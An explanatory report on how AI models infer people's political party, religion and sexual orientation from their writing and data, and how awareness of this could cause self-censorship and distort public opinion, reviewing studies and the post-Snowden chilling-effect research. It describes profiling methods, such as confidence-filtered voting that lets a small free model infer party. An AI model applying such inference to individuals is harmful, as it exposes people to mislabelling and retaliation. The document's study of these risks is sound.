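# How AI inference of private beliefs could distort public opinion and collective decisions

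## What does it mean for AI to infer a belief, and why might that change what people say?

Artificial intelligence systems can estimate things about people that those people have never stated, including which party they support, whether they are religious and whom they are attracted to. For example, a man might never discuss politics online but argue about religion on a debate site, comment on health stories and join discussions about cars and music. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can use those comments to guess whether he is a Republican or a Democrat, and it will be right considerably more often than chance. This ability raises concerns about both privacy and speech. People who know that such guesses are possible may start to hold back or say things they do not believe, which could distort polls, elections and policies that depend on honest expression.

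Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well models could guess people's political party from what they wrote on Debate.org, a debating site whose users could list a party on their profiles, and on Reddit, a large network of discussion forums. For each text, a model guessed a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the guesses for each person, and usually got the best results by taking a majority vote among only the most confident ones. Texts about religion, economics or health allowed better guesses than texts about sport or fashion. The models tended to be more confident when people mentioned Tesla in car forums or Taylor Swift in music forums. The same was true of some terms that both parties use about equally often, such as "minimum wage", which suggests that the models picked up how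 people used a word as well as whether they used it.

This evidence doesn't quite cover the man who never discusses politics. Every Debate.org user in the sample had declared a party. Lee and colleagues chose the Reddit users because their comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats had been well received, and removed the comments in those two forums before the test. So the study shows that a model can infer a party from the other writing of people in the United States who write in English and care enough about politics to have picked a side. Someone with weak or mixed views may well be harder to classify.

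### Guessing, watching and leaking

Attribute inference means estimating a trait that a person has not stated from other information about them. Security researchers distinguish it from data leaks. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), for example, separates it from data extraction, in which an attacker queries a model until it reproduces passages of its training data, including personal details. Unlike a leak, inference does not require the sensitive fact to be recorded anywhere. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes a test in which researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a Reddit post complaining about an intersection where the writer always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The post did not name the city, but the model inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

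Observation means seeing what a person says or does. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to monitor social media in real time, according to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026), which describes an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at Berkeley. The government has sought contractors to write daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". This is observation because the posts themselves contain the criticism. If the agency used the same users' posts about food and football to estimate who was likely to oppose it, that would be attribute inference.

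Silence protects a cautious person from an observer, because someone who never criticises ICE online never appears in the daily summary. It protects them much less from inference, because the guess comes from everything else they have written. Someone who took this seriously might avoid far more subjects, plant misleading signals, or decide that hiding is pointless and speak freely. The last of these would make public debate more honest, and the other two would make it less so. Most of the research concerns people who feel watched, and its findings don't automatically apply to people who expect a machine to guess their beliefs. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of the published work it counted was on attribute inference, and a good part of that deals with the problem as it stood before LLMs.

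### Private views and public ones

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close a coal plant that employs many of its residents. In a secret ballot, a nurse whose brother works there would vote to close it. That is her private preference, meaning what she would say if no one could hold it against her. At the town meeting, with her brother in the next row, she says the plant should stay open. That is her public preference, meaning what she says when others can hear or find out. Stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived pressure is called preference falsification. If she had said nothing at the meeting, that would have been self-censorship, which means withholding a view, question or disclosure out of concern about consequences.

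The same split exists for the town. Private opinion is the distribution of private preferences, such as 60% of the town's adults being willing to vote in secret to close the plant. Public opinion is the distribution of the views people express in public, such as only 43% of those who speak publicly about the plant saying they want it closed. In everyday usage, "public opinion" covers both. A chilling effect occurs when fear of consequences deters people from lawful speech or behaviour, as when the nurse's neighbour decides not to sign a petition because the plant's owner might see the names.

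The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification in 1987. In the model set out in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987), people choose which policy to advocate by weighing their private preferences, the social pressure on them and the satisfaction they get from integrity. A policy that few people favour in private can therefore win strong public support. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) applied the idea to revolutions that nobody saw coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so neither the rulers nor their enemies know how much support would vanish after a small shock.

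In this account, people suffer for saying what they do not mean, but their reputation depends only on the preference they state, because nobody else can see their private one. Attribute inference weakens that assumption. If the plant's owner had a decent estimate of the nurse's real view, her speech at the meeting would protect her less, and she might have to keep up the pretence when writing about other things too.

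The idea of a chilling effect comes from American law. The Supreme Court took it up in the 1950s, in cases about anti-communist statutes, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the first comprehensive account of it in 1978. In the conventional view, which Penney (2022) summarises in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, people censor their own lawful speech and actions because they fear legal punishment or a privacy harm. Penney considers this view too narrow and weakly supported. He thinks chilling effects mostly push people towards what they think the social norm is, so they may say things that fit the norm as well as stay silent.

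That brings Penney close to Kuran, but Kuran's falsifier knows her own mind and calculates what to say, whereas Penney believes that people often conform without noticing. Researchers can therefore identify someone like the nurse by asking survey respondents whether they have held back, but they will miss anyone who drifted into agreement and would sincerely deny any pressure.

Legal scholars, notably Daniel Solove, extended the concept of chilling effects to surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scholars later linked it to corporate profiling, in which companies use data about people to classify them. *Chilling Effects of Profiling Activities* (Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) brought together the literatures on chilling effects and profiling, and treated inferences about users as an essential part of profiling.

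### From a guess to a bad decision

*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) is the closest published work to a full causal argument. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of digital traces by states and companies. The article opens with a graduate student who, after a 2020 order suspended renewals of temporary US work visas, wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but had not because they feared harming their own renewal. The student feared being observed, which involves no inference about private beliefs. In the article's model, a stronger sense of dataveillance leads people to think bad outcomes are more likely, which makes communicating online less attractive and lowers their intention to do it. Uninhibited communication then declines across society.

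Replacing dataveillance with attribute inference, and following the consequences through to collective decisions, gives a chain of six claims:

1. AI can infer the trait.
2. People know or suspect that it can.
3. They fear a consequence.
4. They go silent or misstate their views.
5. The visible distribution of opinion shifts.
6. Decisions that rely on that distribution go wrong.

Each step from inference to changed speech can fail separately. A model may do little better than chance on someone who writes only about sport. Even accurate inference won't change what people say if they haven't heard of it, although a campaign could still use it to target voters. Awareness can also fade. Büchi and colleagues expect open communication to drop suddenly after a data scandal, then recover mostly but not completely. Some people may know about the inference and not mind it. A Democrat in a solidly Democratic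 town, for example, has little reason to object. Others may mind a great deal but respond by protecting their data better, or feel powerless and keep posting.

AI may not need to infer beliefs accurately to change what people say. Büchi and colleagues argue that people who believe they are being monitored can become inhibited whether or not they are right, and the same reasoning would apply to people who believe AI can infer their private views. A model that guessed sexuality no better than chance could still silence people who had read that it worked.

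Widespread silence distorts how opinion appears to be split only if one side goes quiet at a higher rate than the other, which is likely when only that side has something to fear. Suppose the town has 1,000 adults, with 600 for closing the plant and 400 against. If a quarter of each side stop talking about it, 450 supporters and 300 opponents remain, and apparent support for closure is still 60%. If half the supporters fall silent and no opponents do, 300 supporters and 400 opponents remain, and apparent support drops to 43%. The effect on the decision depends on how the town makes it. A referendum by secret ballot in which everyone voted would still return 60% for closure, but a council that relied on what it heard at meetings would keep the plant open against the wishes of most residents.

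### Who might act on the guess

The state can do the most damage because it controls visas, prosecutions and benefits. *Stop the Chill* (2026), an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that US agencies increasingly use AI tools to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. This is mainly observation rather than inference, but intelligence agencies may go further. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the British group Privacy International, concludes that these agencies' AI can probably analyse sentiment and map relationships, and that they use it almost entirely in secret. Both groups campaign against surveillance. Privacy International also reasons partly from the lack of disclosure, so its account describes likely capabilities more than documented practice.

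An employer can withhold a job or a promotion without explaining why. Platforms hold the most data and usually have milder aims, such as choosing advertisements, though Lee and colleagues warn that campaigns could use inferred political alignment to tailor messages to individual voters. Within a family, different traits may matter. A teenager with devout parents might not mind if an advertiser inferred that she had lost her faith, but care very much if her father did.

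Profiling of this kind used to require specialists with large sets of training data, but now a stranger can do it with a simple prompt. *Position* notes that anyone with access to a language model can try to work out the location, occupation or ethnicity of a person they have never met.

How much AI inference deters people from speaking depends on who they think is guessing their beliefs and what that party could do to them. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney draws on social psychology to identify four factors that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the individual, and the power of whoever makes the threat. Attribute inference is weak on observation, because it doesn't require anyone to look at anything the person considers sensitive. It is strong on uncertainty, because people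 rarely learn what a model has inferred about them. It can also be highly personal, since the output is a label attached to one individual. The fourth factor, power, depends entirely on who holds the label.

When an AI guesses someone's beliefs, the consequence that person fears matters as much as the accuracy of the guess. A student who wouldn't mind an advertiser knowing her politics for certain may stay silent over a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing her visa. People also have reason to fear inaccurate guesses, because someone can lose a job over a belief that a model wrongly assigned to them. Even people with nothing to hide therefore have reason to avoid whatever might trigger such a mistake. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists legal sanctions, job loss, social ostracism and violence as consequences that may chill speech, and only legal sanctions require a government.

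American courts have drawn a similar line, though not consistently. The *Texas Law Review* article *Chill* (2026) recounts how the Supreme Court turned away people who said they were inhibited by army surveillance of domestic groups or by the possible interception of their calls abroad, because this "subjective chill" was not a concrete enough harm. But in *Meese v. Keene* it heard the case of an exhibitor of foreign films that the Justice Department had labelled "political propaganda", because he had shown that the label would hurt his reputation and his chances of re-election. An inferred party or religion is also a label that someone else attaches, and the person labelled may never find out.

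## How accurately can AI infer political, religious and sexual attributes?

Accuracy depends on the trait, how common it is and how much the person has written. Language models from 2024 identify a committed American partisan's party about seven times in ten when given that person's comments from a couple of dozen forums. With only one short post by an ordinary user of X, a 2025 model identifies party no more accurately than always guessing the most common answer would. The evidence on religion is thinner, and the best-known figures on sexual orientation come from studies that made the task easier than it would be in real life. All of these studies measure what a model can infer, not whether anyone fell silent as a result.

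### How tastes turn into a guess

Politics, religion and sexuality correlate with many small habits. People befriend those who resemble them, settle among people who live as they do and pick up the vocabulary around them. Lee and colleagues give the examples of driving a pickup truck or an electric car, and of choosing brewed tea or a latte. Even nonpolitical choices like these can differ between groups, so anyone who knows the correlation can infer the trait from the habit.

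Until recently, a computer could infer these traits only by using data on many people whose traits the researcher already knew. A program compared their habits with their declared party, for example, and gave each clue a weight. A large language model can do without such a sample because it learns the correlations while training to predict the next word across an enormous amount of web text. If that text includes thousands of arguments about Tesla, the model's predictions will reflect who tends to make which argument.

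A single remark rarely reveals someone's beliefs, but a model can guess more accurately by combining many remarks. Suppose each guess about a man's party is right 60% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated. A majority of five guesses would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. In practice the mistakes are related. If a model mistakes a left-wing Baptist for a Republican because of his remarks about scripture, it will probably make the same mistake in every thread on religion, and reading more of those threads won't correct it. Accuracy therefore rises more slowly than it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

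### From Facebook Likes to language models

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) brought the problem to wide attention. The study used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers rather than their writing. Its statistical model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, Christians from Muslims in 82% and gay from heterosexual men in 88%. The predictions relied little on obvious clues, since fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group.

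Each of those percentages is the chance that the model, given one person from each group, assigns the higher score to the right one. That is easier than judging whether a particular job applicant is gay, because in the paired test exactly one of the two men is known to be gay.

Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 and other language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and occupation. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The Melbourne "hook turn" example described earlier comes from this study. Researchers have since extended the approach to photographs, synthetic test profiles and, in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), AI agents.

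*GraphProfiler* (2026), a recent successor to this work, links each guess to the posts behind it. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on a benchmark of eight attributes and 84.6% of the time on a second dataset. Removing the posts it cited lowered its success rate much more than removing the same number at random, which means a few posts contain much of the signal. This is useful to designers of tools that hide traits in text.

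These high scores don't carry over to beliefs. Staab and colleagues' eight attributes did not include party, religion or sexual orientation. People can reveal their home city through specific clues, such as mentioning a traffic manoeuvre that hardly any other city uses, but their political views mostly show up as tendencies that many people on the other side share.

### Party, from text that isn't about politics

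Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how well AI can infer party. Their Debate.org sample had 22,265 arguments written by 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, and their Reddit sample had 993 users labelled Republican and 999 labelled Democratic. Because Reddit comments are short, the team combined each user's comments within a forum into one text, which gave about 23 texts per person. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which people can run on their own computers, guessed the writer's party from each text.

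The team reported F1 scores, averaged over the two parties. Each party's F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of people given that party's label who really belong to it, and recall is the share of the party's members who got the label. In an evenly split sample, the score is usually close to plain accuracy, so 0.5 is about what random guessing would get and 0.8 means roughly eight in ten labels are correct.

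On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. Llama scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534, barely better than chance, on Reddit. GPT-4o scored about 0.5 on the texts where it reported the least confidence and more than 0.8 where it reported the most, so its confidence ratings were a fair guide to which guesses were reliable.

Lee and colleagues used this when they combined the guesses about each person in three ways. A plain majority vote counts every guess equally. A confidence-weighted average counts each guess as 0 for Democratic or 1 for Republican, gives confident guesses more weight and rounds the result. The maximum-confidence method keeps only the most confident guesses about the person and takes a vote among those. It did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. Using this method, GPT-4o scored 0.799 on Reddit users from their non-political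 text alone, compared with 0.606 for single texts of that kind. The equivalent score on Debate.org was 0.685, from about 30% of the users' texts.

Arguments about some other subjects revealed people's politics nearly as well as arguments about politics did. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.750 from arguments about politics, 0.742 from religion, 0.698 from science and 0.687 from health. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. Subjects tended to reveal more when their wording resembled political debate and their participants also argued about politics. Entertainment revealed more on Reddit, where the comments were several years newer, and Lee and colleagues suggest that lifestyle topics have become more political. If they are right, a subject can become revealing after someone has written about it.

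Inferring these attributes may not require a language model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments that used fairly simple classifiers, suggested that large language models might detect sensitive traits better. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for party affiliation, training conventional classifiers on 80% of their data. On single non-political texts, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the best of these classifiers, scoring 0.619 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.606 against 0.579 on Reddit. Its lead grew when the team combined texts by user. GPT-4o then scored 0.689 on Reddit, while no conventional classifier passed 0.62. Much of that lead came from the confidence ratings, which the conventional classifiers did not supply. The larger change is practical, because GPT-4o needed no labelled examples from the researchers.

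### How far to trust the 0.799

The Reddit score probably overstates how much innocuous text reveals. The team collected its data in September 2024, about seven weeks before a presidential election. It also treated a forum as non-political unless GPT-4o classed it under politics based on the forum's description. As a result, the non-political set included forums from which someone's party is easy to guess, such as r/MarchAgainstNazis (classed as "Society"), r/FOXNEWS ("News") and a forum for Jordan Peterson memes ("Funny").

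Lee and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They trained a classifier on half of the users to recognise political writing, used it to strip such writing from the other half's non-political texts and ran the test again. The F1 scores on what remained were:

| Basis of the guess | GPT-4o, Debate.org | Llama, Debate.org | GPT-4o, Reddit | Llama, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.608 | 0.615 | 0.578 | 0.528 |
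| Majority vote | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.613 | 0.502 |
| Confidence-weighted average | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.709 | 0.646 |
| Vote among the most confident guesses | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.722 | 0.745 |

An estimate between 0.65 and 0.75 is therefore safer than 0.8. Even that may be too high for Reddit, where the filter was mediocre (F1 score 0.673) and probably let some political content through. The method of combining guesses also matters. On Reddit, a majority vote over all of Llama's guesses was no better than chance, while a vote among its most confident guesses beat GPT-4o. A small free model can therefore make these inferences if its user knows which guesses to ignore.

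The sample also inflates the models' accuracy, because everyone in the study had picked a side. Only 3,511 of the 42,906 debaters in the Debate.org archive qualified. The Reddit party labels were themselves inferred, so five of the researchers checked them by reading 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessing which side each came from. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right 92% of the time. This shows that well-received comments in those forums sound partisan, but not how the commenters vote. For example, a libertarian whose comments did well in r/Conservative would be labeled a Republican.

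The models also had to choose between two parties, in one country and one language. Many Americans belong to neither party. The test's score excludes them, but anyone using the method on the general public would mislabel all of them. The method might do much worse in a country with six parties, or in one where taste in cars is unrelated to politics.

### Newer models and ordinary people

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and later models have since overtaken them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer test on more ordinary people. Its dataset has 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their party, ideology and religiosity in a YouGov survey. The median user had 133 followers, and 34% were neither Democrats nor Republicans.

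As a side test, the team asked three models to infer nine traits from single posts. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, answered often enough to judge its accuracy. It placed people in the correct one of five ideological groups 35% of the time, while always answering "centre" would have scored 31%. On party and religiosity, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. It was 79% accurate on race, but always answering "white" would have scored the same because 79% of the sample was white. It correctly identified 96% of the white authors, but only 17% of the Black authors and 22% of the Hispanic authors.

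These results look much worse than Lee and colleagues', but the tasks were very different. Posts in the X sample averaged 92 characters, and the test did not combine posts by the same person. Lee and colleagues' scores on single texts were also weak, and improved when they pooled guesses and discarded the doubtful ones. The X users were also less partisan, and Claude had more than two answers to choose from. Pagan and colleagues therefore show that one post reveals very little. It is still unknown how well a current model would do with ten years of posts by someone with no declared party.

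The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to guess for between 76% and 99% of posts, depending on the trait. Refusals are a weak protection because they vary with the model and the request. GPT-4o returned a usable answer for more than 96% of Lee and colleagues' texts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), every model complied when asked for account holders' traits, even for suspended accounts. The models guessed politics about as well for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests they may have relied on user names or pictures instead of anything the person had written.

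People give chat assistants text that they would never post. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed when it was given personas whose unstated politics it could infer. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry such inferences from one conversation to the next, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that conversations can reveal things users do not expect, with the leakage building up over repeated use. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its retention of consumer conversations from 30 days to five years for anyone who did not opt out of training.

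### Records that people never wrote

Political campaigns can estimate voters' views without reading their posts. According to *Pushing Voters' Buttons*, consulting firms start with public voter data, such as names, ages, addresses and sometimes party. They add commercial data on home values, donations and interests. Then they survey a representative sample on contested issues and build a model that predicts how people with similar profiles would answer. One firm, HaystaqDNA, scores 200 million American voters on more than 120 political positions. Another, i360, estimates how likely a person is to support gun control or a ban on abortion.

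Some voter files list each voter's party, but issue scores are inferred, and they can reveal that a registered Democrat opposes abortion. Campaigns can tolerate a high error rate in these scores because sending a leaflet to the wrong house costs little more than the postage.

The adverts a person sees carry information about them, probably because advertisers have already chosen their audience. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model using only the adverts from one browsing session guessed the person's preferred party 32% of the time, against 25% for human judges. With each person's sessions combined, Gemini reached 41.6%, well above the baselines, but its F1 score was only 0.26, so it probably did badly on some parties. This is far too unreliable to establish any individual's vote, but it would help someone sort a large group of people by likely party.

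Governments can buy such records too. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony to the US House of Representatives on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes how intelligence agencies combine social media surveillance, location data from brokers and intercepted communications. It argues that AI drastically increases what agencies can do with this data. The testimony concerns capacity and does not show that any agency has accurately estimated what Americans believe.

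### Religion

The 82% from the Likes study applied to telling Christians from Muslims, who often differ in family background, holidays and the pages they follow. It does not help much in judging whether AI could detect that the teenager from the previous section has lost her faith, because she still shares her parents' surname, town and holidays. Pagan and colleagues' survey is closer to her case because it asked how religious people were. In its sample, 60% described themselves as not religious, and Claude's guesses from single posts were no more accurate than guessing "not religious" for everyone.

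When models have little information about a person, they tend to rely on stereotypes. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which religion four models gave to fictional people. The models mostly chose "Christian" or "unaffiliated", and their other choices followed the ethnicity that a name suggested. A model that did this with real people would be right fairly often in the United States, where those two answers cover most people. It would be wrong about people who don't match their group, such as an atheist with a Muslim name.

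Longer records might change this. Location data showing that someone's phone is at a mosque every Friday lunchtime is stronger evidence of their religion than a year of their posts about cooking, and brokers sell such data. But location data comes close to direct observation, since it records where the person went, and people who no longer believe may still attend.

### Sexual orientation

The most disputed claims in this field are about inferring attributes from photographs of faces. Wang and Kosinski (2018) took photographs from an American dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they were seeking. Given one photograph each of a gay and a heterosexual man, their classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Kosinski (2021) reported 72% accuracy in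 telling liberals from conservatives in similar pairs.

Wang and Kosinski thought that part of the signal might come from the shape of the face, perhaps influenced by hormones before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) argued that differences in self-presentation and camera angle could explain the results instead. Their survey of 8,000 Americans found that gay and heterosexual people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up or facial hair. A replication by John Leuner (2019) found that a classifier still beat chance on heavily blurred photographs, which also suggests that the signal does not depend on fine details of the face.

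If the critics are right, people who want to keep their orientation private could avoid the signal by shaving, taking off their glasses or holding the camera differently, which is easier than changing the shape of their jaw. But they would then face pressure to look like everyone else. The photographs also came from people presenting themselves to possible partners, and a passport photograph may reveal much less.

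Inferring sexual orientation from voices calls for similar caution. *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024), an article on the ethics of modelling queer voices, cites several studies of which men sound gay to listeners. A model trained on such ratings would reproduce the listeners' stereotype, whatever the speakers' orientation.

Recent language-model studies have done little to update these figures, since neither Lee and colleagues nor Pagan and colleagues tested sexual orientation. The numbers most people have heard therefore rest on Likes from more than a decade ago and on dating photographs. In a 2021 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Kosinski acknowledged the paradox that measuring a technology's danger also advertises the technology to dictators. Potential targets hear about it too, and they may remember the 81% figure but not that it came from comparing pairs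 of people.

### When the trait is rare

Suppose 5% of people have some trait, and a test is right 80% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait, and the test flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 950 who don't, which is 190 people. Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, or about 17%, have the trait.

In general, if a share *b* of the population has the trait and the test is right with probability *a* in both directions, the share of flagged people who really have it is *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). This gives:

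| Share of people with the trait | Flags that are correct, 80% test | Flags that are correct, 95% test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% |

The top row corresponds to the evenly split samples in the party studies. In a city where one voter in ten is a Republican, an 80% test would be right about only 31% of the people it labelled Republican. The people with the most to fear from exposure often belong to a small local minority, and labels for small minorities are most often wrong. An observer can require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, which makes the flags more reliable but misses more people who have the trait.

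A 17% hit rate is still useful to someone who doesn't care about mistakes, because a flagged person is more than three times as likely as a random one to have the trait. An employer who quietly rejected all 230 flagged applicants would exclude 40 of the 50 people it wanted to avoid, but it would also turn away 190 others, who would have no way to find out why.

Wrongly flagged people therefore have reason to be careful, and in this example they outnumber the rightly flagged by nearly five to one. They would also struggle to clear themselves. No document proves what a person believes in the way a lease proves where someone lives, and a person hiding the belief would also deny it. They can't easily predict the error either, because models err in different ways. In the study of web-browsing models, GPT-4o was less accurate about conservatives, OpenAI's o3 was less accurate about non-conservatives,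 and a small Llama model identified no conservatives.

An even larger share of flags are wrong when officials look for something very rare. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) describes "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Reviewing what students posted is closer to observation than inference, but the same arithmetic applies. If one in 1,000 of 50,000 students held the views officials were looking for, a test that was right 95% of the time would flag about 2,500 students, and fewer than 50 of them would hold those views. The students flagged wrongly could have protected themselves only by avoiding posts that resembled those of the people officials wanted to find.

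## Did people hold back after surveillance was disclosed?

In June 2013, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The first stories revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining data from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, through a programme called PRISM. Later stories covered emails, online chats and browsing histories. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 87% of American adults had heard something about the government collecting such data to monitor terrorism.

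The NSA's own slides dated PRISM's collection from Microsoft to 2007 and from Google to 2009, but public awareness of the surveillance jumped when the program was leaked in June 2013. Researchers could therefore treat the leak as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control that changes one thing at a known moment, and compare what people did online before and after it.

Self-censorship is hard to measure because silence leaves no record. In 1978 Schauer thought that the assumptions about behaviour underlying the chilling effect were "most likely unprovable". Surveys don't solve the problem, since people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour suggests. Page views and search counts at least record what people did.

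### Fewer views of articles on terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the disclosures. To find articles that a nervous reader might avoid, he took the "terrorism" section of a keyword list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and matched it to 48 English-language articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. He used the list so that he wouldn't have to pick the topics himself, and didn't assume that readers had heard of it.

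To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions, such as how likely they were to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about it. The question with the highest average, 2.62, asked whether they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. That average is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the ratings suggest mild unease more than fear.

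He then counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all. The monthly average was 2.78 million before the disclosures and 2.25 million after, a fall of 19%.

Comparing averages can mislead, though. If an article started with 100,000 views a month and lost 1,000 every month as its readers moved to other sites, its average over the same 32 months would be 17% lower after the disclosures than before, even if none of its readers had heard of Snowden.

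An interrupted time series deals with this problem by fitting one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. Penney used the standard equation:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event + error

β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before the event, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the event, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. For the imaginary article, β₁ would be −1,000 and both β₂ and β₃ would be zero. If people abruptly stopped reading about terrorism, β₂ would be negative. If readership then fell faster each month than it had before the event, β₃ would be negative too. The method cannot separate one cause from another, so β₂ also includes the effect of anything else that happened in June 2013.

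Excluding one article on Hamas, Penney estimated that monthly views fell immediately by just under 25% after the disclosures. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month after them. With the Hamas article included, the immediate fall was 995,085 views a month, more than 30% of the total for May, but there was no significant change in trend. The article distorted the results because people viewed it more than 900,000 times in November 2012 and 1.2 million times in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 times in an ordinary month.

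He ran the same analysis on other sets of articles, which he expected surveillance to affect less or not at all:

| Articles | Immediate fall, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism, the most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
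| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | No |

Views of Wikipedia's most popular articles, on subjects such as *Breaking Bad* and the World Cup, didn't change significantly either.

The 15% fall across Wikipedia matters most for judging the headline result, because whatever caused it, perhaps just students going on holiday in June, probably affected the terrorism articles too. Penney accepted this and calculated that it left a fall of about 10 percentage points to explain, which is a fairer summary of his finding than 30%.

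The comparison with the security articles is less clear. Penney fitted each group separately and found falls of 26% and 19%, which are not far apart. After he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the one before, the falls were 25% and 7%. The correction strengthens the case for a chilling effect, but that case rests on a few dozen articles and 32 monthly totals.

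### Fewer risky searches on Google

Penney borrowed his approach from *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014). Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, expected the disclosures to have an effect, while Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, suspected they would not.

They chose 282 search terms from the Homeland Security list, Google's 50 top searches of 2013, and a list of embarrassing subjects that young professionals at a start-up incubator had drawn up. They then collected weekly 2013 figures for the United States and its ten largest trading partners from Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly 6,000 people on Mechanical Turk each rated one term on several measures, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or a friend.

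The raters considered few terms dangerous, even on the Homeland Security list. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 for trouble with the government and "dirty bomb" 3.74, but "pork", from the same list, scored 1.16. The average across all 282 terms was 1.55, so "north korea", at 1.75, counted as riskier than average although hardly anyone would expect to get into trouble for searching it.

Both estimates of the fall in circulation come from Marthews and Tucker. In April 2014, Tucker wrote that US searches for government-sensitive terms had fallen by around 5%. Wittes (2014) published her account as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, and both Penney and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cite the figure. The revised paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), estimates a fall of roughly 10% across all eleven countries for terms that raters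 thought more likely than average to cause trouble with the government.

The revised paper's underlying estimate is a fall of about two index points relative to less sensitive terms. The average index value was 13, which would make the fall closer to 15%, so the percentage evidently depends on the baseline. The estimate for the United States alone was 3.3 points. These are all modest changes in behaviour.

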